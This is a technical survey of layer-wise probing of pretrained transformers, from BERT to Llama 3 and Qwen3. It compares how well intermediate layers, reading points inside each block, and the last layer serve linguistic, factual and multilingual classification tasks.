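# Whether intermediate layers of pretrained transformers hold useful features that last-layer adaptation discards

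## Layers, probes and ways of adapting a pretrained transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, into a list of vectors and revises those vectors in each of its layers. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of data with a general goal, usually predicting missing or upcoming words. Users then adapt the pretrained model to narrower tasks, and most methods of adaptation use only the vectors from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) describe a common assumption that these final vectors are the most useful. The assumption may be wrong, because an earlier layer might hold a feature that the new task needs and that the last layer either lacks or holds only in a form that a simple classifier cannot use.

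Suppose someone wants to sort Indonesian news headlines into clickbait and ordinary news, and has sixteen labelled headlines of each kind. They have a copy of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Instead of retraining the model, they freeze its weights, run each headline through it and train a small classifier on the vectors that come out. The model has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word, so they must choose which layer's vectors to give the classifier.

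Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of layer in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They used 24 classification tasks across 31 languages, including Indonesian clickbait detection, with 8 to 16 training examples per label. Reading Llama 3 8B at 60% of its depth (layer 19) gave an average accuracy of 61.3%, against 59.9% for the last layer. The gain is modest, and they chose 60% after seeing where their models did best on these same tasks, but reading that layer required no extra labels or training.

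### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, which this report also calls layers. Each block has two steps. The attention step mixes a weighted combination of information from other tokens into each token's vector. The feedforward step applies a small two-stage network to each vector separately.

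Neither step replaces the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) stands for the token vectors after l blocks, h(0) for the embeddings, and f for the combined change a block makes through attention and then the feedforward step. Each block has its own weights, so f differs between blocks. The last layer h(L) is the embedding plus the unweighted sum of the changes made by all L blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the blocks communicate, where each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back.

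Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range, complicates this. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer and the later language model BERT normalise after each addition (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*). Each normalisation rescales everything added so far, so the stream in these models is not quite a running total. The later arrangement normalises only the input to each step, inside f, and leaves the sum alone until one final normalisation just before the prediction. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have moved to this placement or to a variant that normalises both the input and the output of each step.

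The placement of normalisation matters when comparing layers. With input-only normalisation, the vectors can grow exponentially with depth, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* also notes, and a classifier with a penalty on large weights will behave differently on large vectors than on small ones. In their experiments on vision models, Odonnat and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising every feature before fitting the classifier.

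Layers are easy to read separately because each block outputs as many vectors as it receives, at the same width, so a classifier of one shape fits every layer. A single run of the model produces the vectors for all layers, and the run can stop early if only an intermediate layer is needed. However, a given direction may have different meanings at different layers. Elhage and colleagues argue that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also report what they call hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by writing the negative of what they read. The models they analysed in detail were toy transformers with at most two layers.

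A few of the newest models depart from the plain sum. Kimi (2026) describes its K3 model as retrieving representations selectively across depth instead of accumulating them uniformly. Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that the input to each step in this design is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with learned weights that can differ from token to token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead widens the stream into four parallel streams with learned mappings between them, as Sebastian Raschka reports. Both designs change what "the vector at layer l" refers to, so findings from ordinary transformers may not apply to them unchanged.

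### Why pretraining singles out the last layer

Two pretraining objectives dominate for text. In next-token prediction, which the GPT models use, each token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, and the model predicts the next token. In masked-token prediction, which BERT uses, the model fills in hidden tokens from the context on both sides.

The two objectives share a feature that matters a great deal here, which is that the loss depends directly on the last layer alone. In the notation above, and leaving out the final normalisation, the loss for one prediction is

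loss = −log softmax_t(U h(L))

where U is the model's own output matrix, with one row per entry in its vocabulary, and softmax_t is the probability that results for the correct token t. Training adjusts the earlier blocks too, but only through their effect on h(L). Nothing in the formula requires an intermediate layer to be easy for a linear classifier to read.

The asymmetry is greater in a next-token model. Take the sentence opening "The bank raised its interest". The last-layer vector at "interest" serves only to make "rates" a likely continuation, since no other token attends to it. Later tokens, perhaps many sentences on, can also draw on the vectors at the same position in earlier layers through attention. Keeping a feature that matters for the rest of the document, such as the topic or the tone, is therefore more useful in the middle of the network than at the end. This argument rests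 only on the architecture, so measurement is needed to show how strong the effect is in trained models.

### Probes, pooling and heads

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, the usual tool for measuring what information a layer holds. The probe is a classifier of the form softmax(W h + b), fitted to predict the labels from the features h of one layer in a trained network. Only W and b are trained, so fitting the probe doesn't change the network, and for this reason Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points. The fitting problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. If a linear probe can extract some information from a layer, that information is linearly accessible there, but researchers disagree about what else a probe's success or failure proves.

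In Alain and Bengio's best-known result, the error of linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the sixteenth. The network had been trained to sort images into the same thousand categories that the probes predicted, so the training loss directly pushed its last layer to make those categories linearly separable. In their account, any separation in the earlier layers was a by-product. The result supports reading the last layer for that task, but it may not carry over to a language model used to classify clickbait headlines, because nobody trained that model's last layer to separate clickbait from news.

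A probe for a whole text needs one vector, but the model produces one per token, so these must be pooled. Odonnat and colleagues average the vectors of all content tokens, leaving out padding and special markers. Other common choices are the vector of a special summary token or that of the last token, which in a next-token model is the only one that can draw on the entire text. The choice matters because averaging can obscure information that a single token carries.

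With h(L) now standing for the pooled vector, last-layer adaptation trains a new output head and nothing else:

y = W h(L)

The vector y holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The table compares this method with the alternatives for Llama 3 8B and two labels, leaving out bias terms.

| Method | Output | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer head | y = W h(L) | 8,192 |
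| Probe at layer l | y = W h(l) | 8,192 |
| Head on all 32 layers | y = W₁h(1) + … + W₃₂h(32) | 262,144 |
| Full fine-tuning | y = W h(L), with h(L) itself changing | about 8 billion |

Moving the probe to another layer adds no weights. A head on all the layers includes the last-layer head as a special case, with the other 31 matrices set to zero, so it can always fit the training data at least as well, though that is a doubtful advantage with only 32 headlines to learn from. One smaller version learns a single mixing weight per layer and applies one shared W.

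Because h(L) is the sum of the embedding and each block's change, W h(L) applies the same matrix W to every term. The last-layer head therefore cannot use an early contribution while ignoring a later one along the same direction, but the larger head can because it has separate matrices.

Full fine-tuning trains the head and all the pretrained weights together, so the network can change its last layer to suit the new task. Odonnat and colleagues tested a small vision transformer on images unlike its pretraining data and found that probes did best at intermediate layers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, probe accuracy increased steadily with depth.

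### Sample efficiency and step efficiency

Reading features from a better layer could reduce the number of labelled examples a method needs to reach a given performance (sample efficiency) or the number of training updates it needs (step efficiency). A method can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

The following figures are invented. Method A reads the last layer, and method B reads a middle one. The first table gives each method's test accuracy after training until it stops improving.

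| Labelled examples | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Method B | 68% | 75% | 80% | 82% |

B reaches 75% with 64 examples and A needs 256, so B is four times as sample-efficient at that level. We can then fix the number of examples at 256 and count updates.

| Training updates | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 66% | 72% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
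| Method B | 52% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

A reaches 75% in 100 updates and B in 300. B could be slower because its features are poorly scaled, which slows the optimiser without making the features less informative. The comparison also depends on the target. A never reaches 80%, so their speeds can't be compared at that target.

Training steps also differ in how much compute they take. With a frozen model, one can compute the features once and store them. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could train on 6,000 a second when they read stored features from disk. Full fine-tuning can't reuse stored features, because the features change with every update. Saving a thousand steps therefore saves very little compute when training a probe, but a substantial amount when training a model's eight billion weights.

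### Three meanings of "discards"

The claim that last-layer adaptation discards useful features can mean three different things, and the remedy depends on which of them is true.

The last layer may lack the information. Each layer is a function of the one before. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, therefore guarantees that the last layer's full set of token vectors contains no more information about the label than any earlier layer's, and it may contain less. This guarantee does not extend to a single token's vector, which can gain information from other tokens through attention, or to a pooled average. If the information is gone, no head on the last layer can recover it, however large the head or the training set. The remaining options are to read an earlier layer or change the pretrained weights.

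The information may also still be present in a later layer but be harder to read. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to run. For example, one entry of a middle layer might be +1 for clickbait and −1 for news, while a second entry holds an unrelated sign, also +1 or −1. A later block then replaces the first entry with the product of the two. Multiplying the new entries together recovers the label perfectly, so no information has been lost, but a linear boundary can no longer separate clickbait from news. A non-linear head could still separate them, given enough examples to learn the multiplication.

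In the third sense, the information is linearly accessible in the last layer, but the adaptation method fails to use it. With 32 headlines and 4,096 features, many settings of W classify the training set without error. A penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot, so a weak but reliable signal for clickbait may get almost no weight. More labels or a better-chosen penalty could be enough to fix this. Reading an earlier layer where the same signal is stronger would also help, so a gain from that layer does not by itself show which of the three senses applies.

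## Which kinds of linguistic and factual knowledge appear at which depth

Most of the detailed measurements of what each layer holds date from 2018 to 2020 and concern BERT. Its smaller version has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, roughly a seventieth as many as Llama 3 8B, and its larger version has 24 layers. The studies mostly tested linguistic knowledge, such as whether a probe could tell from a token's vector that the word is a noun, or which other word it depends on. These tasks are quite different from clickbait detection, but every word in a sentence supplies a labelled example, so the probes have far more training data than 32 headlines provide, and small differences between layers are easier to see.

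### Seventeen tasks on six models

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, fitted linear probes to every layer of six frozen models. Three were versions of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Two of these use recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, and the third uses a six-layer transformer. All three learned from the same 800 million tokens of news, so differences between them come from the architecture. The other three models were OpenAI's first GPT, a 12-layer next-token model, and the two sizes of BERT.

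The seventeen probing tasks cover single words (part of speech), stretches of text (names of people and places) and pairs of words. One pair task is to determine whether one word depends grammatically on another, as "red" does on "car". Another is coreference, which is to determine whether two expressions, such as "Marie Curie" and "she", refer to the same thing. The table gives scores out of 100 for selected layers of the larger BERT, where layer 0 is the embeddings.

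| Layer | Part of speech | Names | Grammatical dependency | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 54.0 | 82.2 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 95.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 85.4 | 75.9 |
| 12 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| 16 | 96.7 | 84.3 | 89.4 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 96.1 | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| 24 (last) | 92.6 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| Best layer | 96.7 (13 and 14) | 84.4 (17) | 89.6 (17) | 81.1 (21) |

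The last layer is worse than the best one on all four tasks. For parts of speech, the error rate more than doubles, from 3.3% at the best layer to 7.4% at the last. For names, the last layer scores below layer 8. The smaller BERT's last layer is also worse than its best, but the gaps are much smaller, at 0.9 points for parts of speech and 2.1 points for names.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of transformers transfer best, though in the larger BERT most of the peaks fall between layers 13 and 19, somewhat past the middle. In the first GPT, however, the last layer is best for names and for supertagging, a fine-grained grammatical labelling task.

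In recurrent networks, unlike transformers, the first layer is the best for most tasks. In the original two-layer ELMo, it averages 79.1 against 77.7 for the second. To find out why, the team trained a new output classifier on each ELMo layer to predict neighbouring words, ELMo's pretraining task. In the recurrent versions, each layer predicted words at least as well as the one below it. In the transformer version, the top layer was again the best, but the layers below it did not improve steadily. In all three versions, the layers that were better at predicting words tended to be worse at the linguistic tasks. The team's explanation is that a fixed-width vector must trade general features against features that serve the pretraining task.

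A low score from a linear probe could also mean that the information is present in a form the probe can't use. Liu and colleagues tested this on the original ELMo by replacing the linear probe with stronger ones. The first was a small network with one hidden layer, which, like the linear probe, takes a single word's vector as input. The second, with slightly fewer weights, passed the whole sentence through a small recurrent network (an LSTM) before a linear classifier. They also tried a much larger combination of the two to estimate the highest score the features would allow.

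| Probe | Finding grammatical errors | Naming the phrase three levels above a word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| One hidden layer | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| Small LSTM, then linear | 48.9 | 85.0 |
| Large two-way LSTM, then hidden layer | 48.3 | 90.4 |

For detecting grammatical errors, adding just a hidden layer recovers nearly everything that the other probes do. The information was already in the word's own vector, but a linear boundary could not separate it. For identifying the phrase three levels up in the sentence's grammatical tree, access to the other words helps much more than the hidden layer does. The team concludes that the pretrained vectors do not capture what this task needs. It seems safer to conclude only that the word's own vector lacks it, since the LSTM builds its answer from the vectors of the neighbouring words. A stronger probe can also learn part of a task by itself,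 which is why later researchers added control tasks.

### How Tenney and colleagues place a task at a depth

A probe trained on a single layer misses part of the evidence for a label if that evidence is spread over several layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore gave their probes several layers at once and used two methods to work out which layers mattered. They kept BERT frozen and used eight labelling tasks. In each task, the probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

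The first method mixes all the layers. For word i, the probe receives

h_i = γ (s(0) h_i(0) + s(1) h_i(1) + … + s(L) h_i(L))

where γ is a learned scale and the weights s(0) to s(L) are positive and add up to one. Training sets these weights together with the probe, separately for each task. Tenney and colleagues then compute the average layer, with each layer counted according to its weight:

centre of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

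A high value means that the probe relied mostly on late layers.

The second method adds layers one at a time. The first probe sees only the embeddings, the next sees the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer l is the score of the probe that has it minus the score of the probe that stops one layer earlier:

Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l−1)

The average layer, this time with each layer counted according to its gain, is the expected layer:

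expected layer = (1·Δ(1) + … + L·Δ(L)) / (Δ(1) + … + Δ(L))

This is roughly the depth at which the probe first gets an example right, excluding examples it gets right from the embeddings alone and examples it never gets right.

An invented four-layer model shows how the two can differ.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Score with layers up to this one | 60 | 70 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
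| Gain | – | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.7, and the expected layer is (10 + 16 + 6) / 20 = 1.6. Most examples need only the first two layers, but the probe puts its largest weight on layer 3, where the harder ones become solvable.

The larger BERT behaved much like this. For many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many labels. Both methods nevertheless put the tasks in the same order:

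1. part of speech
2. constituents (which words form a phrase)
3. dependencies (which word depends on which)
4. semantic roles (who did what to whom)
5. coreference

Older language-processing software ran its separate programs in roughly this order, which explains the paper's title. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order, with each task at about the same fraction of the model's depth.

Users can't rely on the expected layer to decide which layer to read, because each probe in the second method also uses all the earlier layers. If layer 20 no longer contained a word's part of speech, the probe could still get it from layer 5. A gain of zero at layer 20 means that the layer adds nothing new, but it could also have lost information. The separate probes of Liu and colleagues are better evidence of whether it has.

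### Disputes about the order

The order is clearer for grammar than for meaning. For two semantic tasks, classifying the relation between two nouns and describing the properties of a participant in an event, Tenney and colleagues found mixing weights close to uniform and gains across nearly all layers. The position of named entities is also unclear. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but in the results the model solves many entity examples at layer 1 and the rest gradually over the remaining layers.

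This order is an average over many sentences, and single sentences often break it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place, then relabel it as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing that was "smoked". Here the semantic role, which the order places late, corrects the earlier entity label.

The scores from Liu and colleagues allow a partial check of this order with a different method. In the larger BERT, the results fit, with scores peaking at layers 13 and 14 for parts of speech, layer 17 for grammatical dependency and layer 21 for coreference. In the first GPT, the last two are reversed, with coreference peaking at layer 5 and grammatical dependency at layer 9. The reversal is weak evidence, because GPT's best coreference score is only three points above that of GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector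 in every sentence. But it is a reason not to assume that a next-token model follows BERT's order.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the mixing method on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. It reports a similar order of tasks in both, but the mixing weights had several peaks and valleys instead of one clear maximum, so useful information was spread over many layers. Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) review earlier work in *BERTnesia* and note a consensus that basic patterns such as part of speech emerge in the lower layers. They found conflicting results on semantics, with some studies placing it evenly across the network and others in the final layers.

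Researchers also disagree about what the order means. The word "pipeline" suggests that the upper layers exist to compute meaning from grammar. Liu and colleagues think it more likely that the upper layers contain some semantic features because those features happen to help predict words. On their view, a different pretraining objective could produce a different order.

In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) still use the simple division into lexical lower layers, syntactic middle layers and semantic upper layers. They work with models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, but the studies they cite for this division date from 2019.

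### Facts that the last layer gets wrong

*BERTnesia* mainly studies factual knowledge. Wallat and colleagues gave BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___" and checked whether its top-ranked word was correct. BERT's own output head works only on the last layer, so they trained a new head for each of the 12 layers on Wikipedia text, using BERT's usual masked-token objective and keeping the rest of the model frozen. Each head has about 24 million weights, far more than a linear probe.

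They then compared the last layer with all layers taken together, on four collections of facts.

| Collection | Example | Last layer correct | All layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (41 types of relation) | The capital of Germany is *Berlin* | 29% | 34% |
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | Eyolf Kleven was born in *Copenhagen* | 10% | 15% |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | Rocks are *solid* | 15% | 21% |
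| Squad | Nathan Alterman was a *poet* | 13% | 20% |

For the test sentence "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", layer 10 correctly predicts Philadelphia, but the last layer ranks it 26th. The team estimates that the last layer gets wrong about 18% of the T-REx facts that BERT gets right at some layer, and about a third of such facts in the other collections.

"Forgotten" is probably too strong. The average score rises steadily up to the last layer, so the totals can exceed the last layer's score only if a fact counts as known whenever any of the 12 heads gets it right. That gives the full model 12 tries at each fact and the last layer one. If London and Paris score almost equally as someone's birthplace, small differences between heads will sometimes produce the right city by luck. A fairer comparison would train 12 heads on the last layer, each from a different random start, and count a fact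 as known if any of them got it right. Without that comparison, the figures are an upper limit on what the last layer loses.

The results for whole relation types do not have this problem, and they are much less striking. Only 7% of the 41 relation types in T-REx, or about three, had a higher average score at an intermediate layer than at the last. The score for "member of", for example, fell in the last layers. In the extended version of the paper, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) count a relation type only if the difference is statistically significant, and the figure is still 7%. By contrast, the scores of about 15% of relation types roughly doubled in the last layer.

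On average, BERT's last layer is the best single layer for reading facts, and scores climb steeply after layer 8. Wallat and colleagues point out that their test favours this result because BERT's last layers learned to fill in blanks, which is also the test's task. Part of the late rise may therefore reflect skill at that task rather than stored knowledge. The 2021 version suggests that the rise may also come late because a model needs to match different mentions of an entity before it can attach facts to it. Tenney and colleagues had found that the centre of gravity for this matching, called coreference, was at layer 16 of the 24-layer BERT, two thirds of the way up.

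The last layer's advantage also depends on the task the model was last trained on. After BERT was fine-tuned on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset in which the answer is a passage of the supplied text, its last layer got only 6% of T-REx right, against 15% for all layers together. An intermediate layer now did better than the last for 43% of relation types. A version fine-tuned to rank search results kept far more factual knowledge than the SQuAD version, with 23% right at the last layer, perhaps because judging a passage's relevance requires knowing how things are related. Up to layer 6, the fine-tuned models in the comparison held nearly as much factual knowledge as the original.

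### Harder concepts in larger models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) probed nine newer next-token models, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to one with 14 billion and including two sizes each of Gemma and Llama 2. Their linear probes gave a yes-or-no answer about a whole text instead of labelling words. The nine datasets cover facts (is this city in that country?), emotion and tone (is this film review positive, is this headline sarcastic?) and reasoning (is the coin still heads up after these flips?). They trained each probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest.

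One hypothesis is that models represent simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers. The depth at which a concept appears is called its "concept depth". Accuracy on the city statements rises sharply in the lower layers and then stays near 100%. Accuracy on hate speech detection levels off early, at up to 80%. Counterfact, a set of harder factual statements, requires deeper layers and reaches lower accuracy than many of the other datasets.

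Larger models in the same family usually reached their plateau at a smaller fraction of their depth, and their best layer scored higher. In a test on Gemma 2B, adding a meaningless string such as "aaa" before the text made the plateau start at a later layer, as did storing the weights with 8 bits each. A useful layer in one model may therefore be at a different relative depth in a larger model from the same family or in a compressed copy.

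The general claim that probes need deeper layers for harder datasets has weaker support, partly because the team calls a dataset easy if probes do well on it at an early or middle layer. That makes the claim partly true by definition. The team also measured difficulty independently, by the accuracy of three chat models that simply answered the questions, but the two measures don't agree well. The chat models got 65% on CommonClaim (a set of common-knowledge statements) and 66% on sarcasm, both of which the team calls easy, but 70% on StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and 71% on Counterfact, two of the three datasets it calls complex.

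Jin and colleagues' measure of where accuracy levels off also has a problem. They define the "converging point" as the deepest layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3% from the layer before. On any curve that is flat at the end, this is the last layer. But the converging points they report vary a good deal between models and datasets, so they presumably used a different rule in practice.

The two reasoning datasets are the most interesting for choosing a layer. In all nine models, accuracy on StrategyQA and on the coin flips peaks in the middle layers and then falls. If harder concepts simply appeared later, accuracy should have been highest at the last layer. The peaks are not high, since accuracy on StrategyQA doesn't reliably exceed 70%. Only 100 of the 500 coin-flip questions are left for testing, so a difference of a few points between two layers could be chance, but a similar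 pattern in nine models is harder to explain by chance.

These results extend the BERT findings to models up to a hundred times larger, but they do not test whether linguistic features appear across the layers in the same order, from parts of speech to coreference. A yes-or-no question about a whole review mixes vocabulary, grammar and meaning, and a probe may get most of its accuracy from a few telling words.

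### The cost of choosing one layer

Because tasks peak at different depths, any fixed layer scores below the best layer on some of them. The table uses Liu and colleagues' scores for the larger BERT to show how many points a fixed layer loses on each task compared with that task's best layer. The task in the last row is to identify the meaning of a preposition, such as whether "at" refers to a place or a time.

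| Task | Layer 14 | Layer 19 | Layer 24 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Names | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Coreference | 6.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Meaning of prepositions | 2.2 | 4.2 | 11.4 |

Layer 14 is among the best for parts of speech but poor for coreference, while layer 19 is a good compromise except on prepositions. The last layer falls further short of the best layer than layer 19 does on every task in the table. In this model, moving a few layers down from the top gives most of the benefit, and finding the exact best layer for each task adds much less. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* advises against using any single best layer, because information was spread across layers in the Dutch and multilingual models. One alternative is a learned mix of layers, as in Tenney and colleagues' first method.

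The best layer depends on the task, and is sometimes the last. In the first GPT, it is layer 4 or 5 for parts of speech, 5 for coreference, 9 for grammatical dependency and 12, the last, for names. Using layer 5 to find names because it works best for coreference would give slightly worse results than using the last layer.

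## How far intermediate layers beat the last one on whole-text tasks

The best layer for labelling single words may not be the best for text embeddings, which are pooled vectors that represent whole texts. Several teams have compared layers on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of tasks for testing these embeddings.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues used 32 English tasks from MTEB: ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on classifying pairs of texts. For classification, the benchmark trains a small probe on each layer's vectors. For most of the other tasks, it compares the vectors directly, such as by the angle between them, so no trained head can compensate for poorly scaled features.

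The team tested every layer of models from five families: BERT, Llama 3, Pythia, LLM2Vec and Mamba. Llama 3 and Pythia are next-token transformers. LLM2Vec converts a next-token model into a text embedder. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary through the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gains ranged from 2% to 16%, but the text does not link the 16% to a particular model.

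An earlier paper from the same group gives figures for three models on 32 MTEB tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, report these average scores:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain in points | Tasks where the last layer is not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec, 8 billion weights | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 | 96.6% |
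| Mamba, 130 million | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 | 100% |

All three gains are near the bottom of the range in the later paper. Two of the models are very small by current standards, and the large one gained the least.

### Eight reading points in each block

Odonnat and colleagues (2026), whose Llama 3 8B comparison opened this report, tested newer models and also looked inside the blocks. A block computes several intermediate results before it outputs h(l), and a probe can read any of them. The table lists the eight points that Odonnat and colleagues read, in the order the block computes them, with their widths in Llama 3 8B.

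| Reading point | Content | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | The stream, rescaled for the attention step | 4,096 |
| Attention output | The change that attention will add | 4,096 |
| First sum | The stream after that addition | 4,096 |
| Second normalisation | The first sum, rescaled for the feedforward step | 4,096 |
| First feedforward stage | A wider vector computed from the rescaled one | 14,336 |
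| Activation | The wider vector after a non-linear function | 14,336 |
| Feedforward output | The change that the feedforward step will add | 4,096 |
| Second sum | The stream after the block, h(l) | 4,096 |

They measured every gain against the usual choice, which is the stream after the last block:

gain(l, m) = accuracy(l, m) − accuracy(last layer, stream)

Here l is the layer and m the reading point, which they call the module. They then defined three oracle gains, each of which is the highest gain in some set of options:

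- layer gain: the best gain over all layers, always reading the stream
- module gain: the best gain over the eight reading points of the last layer
- joint gain: the best gain over all layers and all reading points

"Oracle" means that the choice depends on test results, which a user wouldn't have. The joint gain is never smaller than either of the other two, because the joint choice includes all their options.

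The language tests covered nine models and the 24 multilingual classification tasks described earlier. The models have 284 layers in total, and probing eight reading points in each layer on all 24 tasks took more than 54,000 evaluations. The table shows the last layer's average accuracy and the gain in percentage points from three alternatives.

| Model | Last layer | Stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth | Best of all points (joint gain) |
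|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |
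| Average | 58.5 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.9 |

Moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth gains only half a point on average if it still reads the residual stream, and it lowers the score on the smallest Llama. Reading the output of the second normalisation at the same depth gains 2.4 points and improves all nine models. Even with the best layer for each model, reading the residual stream gains only roughly 1.1 points, about 39% of the gain from choosing both the layer and where to read within it.

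The gain from the second normalisation also grows with model size within each family. Three sizes per family are too few to tell whether the gain would keep growing, and none of these benchmark comparisons includes a model above 12 billion weights.

### How much of the gain comes from depth

The second normalisation adds no information to the stream. In these models it divides each token's vector x by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

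normalised x = g · x / rms(x)

Here rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x, and g holds one constant per entry. A probe could gain from this rescaling in two ways.

The first is through pooling. Suppose a headline has ten tokens, nine with vectors of length 1 and one with a vector of length 50. The long vector will almost entirely determine the average. If the block first brings all ten vectors to a similar length, each token has a similar influence on the average.

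The second is through the penalty on large weights, which disadvantages features that vary little. The constants in g can enlarge such a feature or shrink others that would dominate it.

Standardising every feature, as Odonnat and colleagues did for their vision models, would remove the second effect. For the language probes, they don't mention standardising, only logistic regression with an ordinary weight penalty and at most 100 iterations. Some of the 2.4 points may therefore come from better scaling instead of better features. Standardising would not remove the pooling effect, because the long token dominates the average before the features are standardised.

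But scaling alone can't explain the whole gain. If it did, reading a normalised vector at the last layer should work about as well as reading one at 60% depth. The module gain covers that option, and in eight of the nine models it is no larger than the layer gain, which averages about 1.1 points. Even if the ninth model's module gain equalled its full joint gain, the average module gain could not be much above 1.3 points. So at least a point of the gain comes from depth once the features are normalised.

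| | Stream | Second normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0 (baseline) | at most about +1.3 |
| 60% depth | +0.5 | +2.4 |

The middle layers hold features that suit these tasks better, but much of their advantage seems to appear only after the raw stream is scaled.

The vision results are consistent with this. With standardised features, the second normalisation was the best reading point in 9% of cases, only slightly more than the residual stream's 6%, whereas it was the best point in eight of the nine language models. This comparison is only suggestive, because images and text differ in many other ways.

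The baseline may also be a little unfair to the last layer, because it uses the raw residual stream, whereas many users would read the last layer after the model's final normalisation. A fairer experiment would include the normalised output and standardise the features at every layer.

### Sentiment gains most

Averages over 24 tasks conceal a sharp split. Eight of the tasks ask whether a text is positive or negative in tone, in languages from Bulgarian to Hindi. The other sixteen cover news topics, legal texts, grammatical acceptability, sarcasm, clickbait and similar labels. Averaging the per-task results separately for the two groups gives these gains over the last layer:

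| Tasks | Stream at 60% depth | Second normalisation at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sentiment tasks | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Sixteen other tasks | −1.1 | +1.0 |

For the sixteen other tasks, moving to the middle of the residual stream lowers the average score. Scores fall by 4.7 points on sorting tweets by topic and by 5.4 on classifying Italian court decisions. The largest gain is on Polish reviews, where accuracy rises from 44.3% to 53.2% in the stream and 55.2% after the second normalisation.

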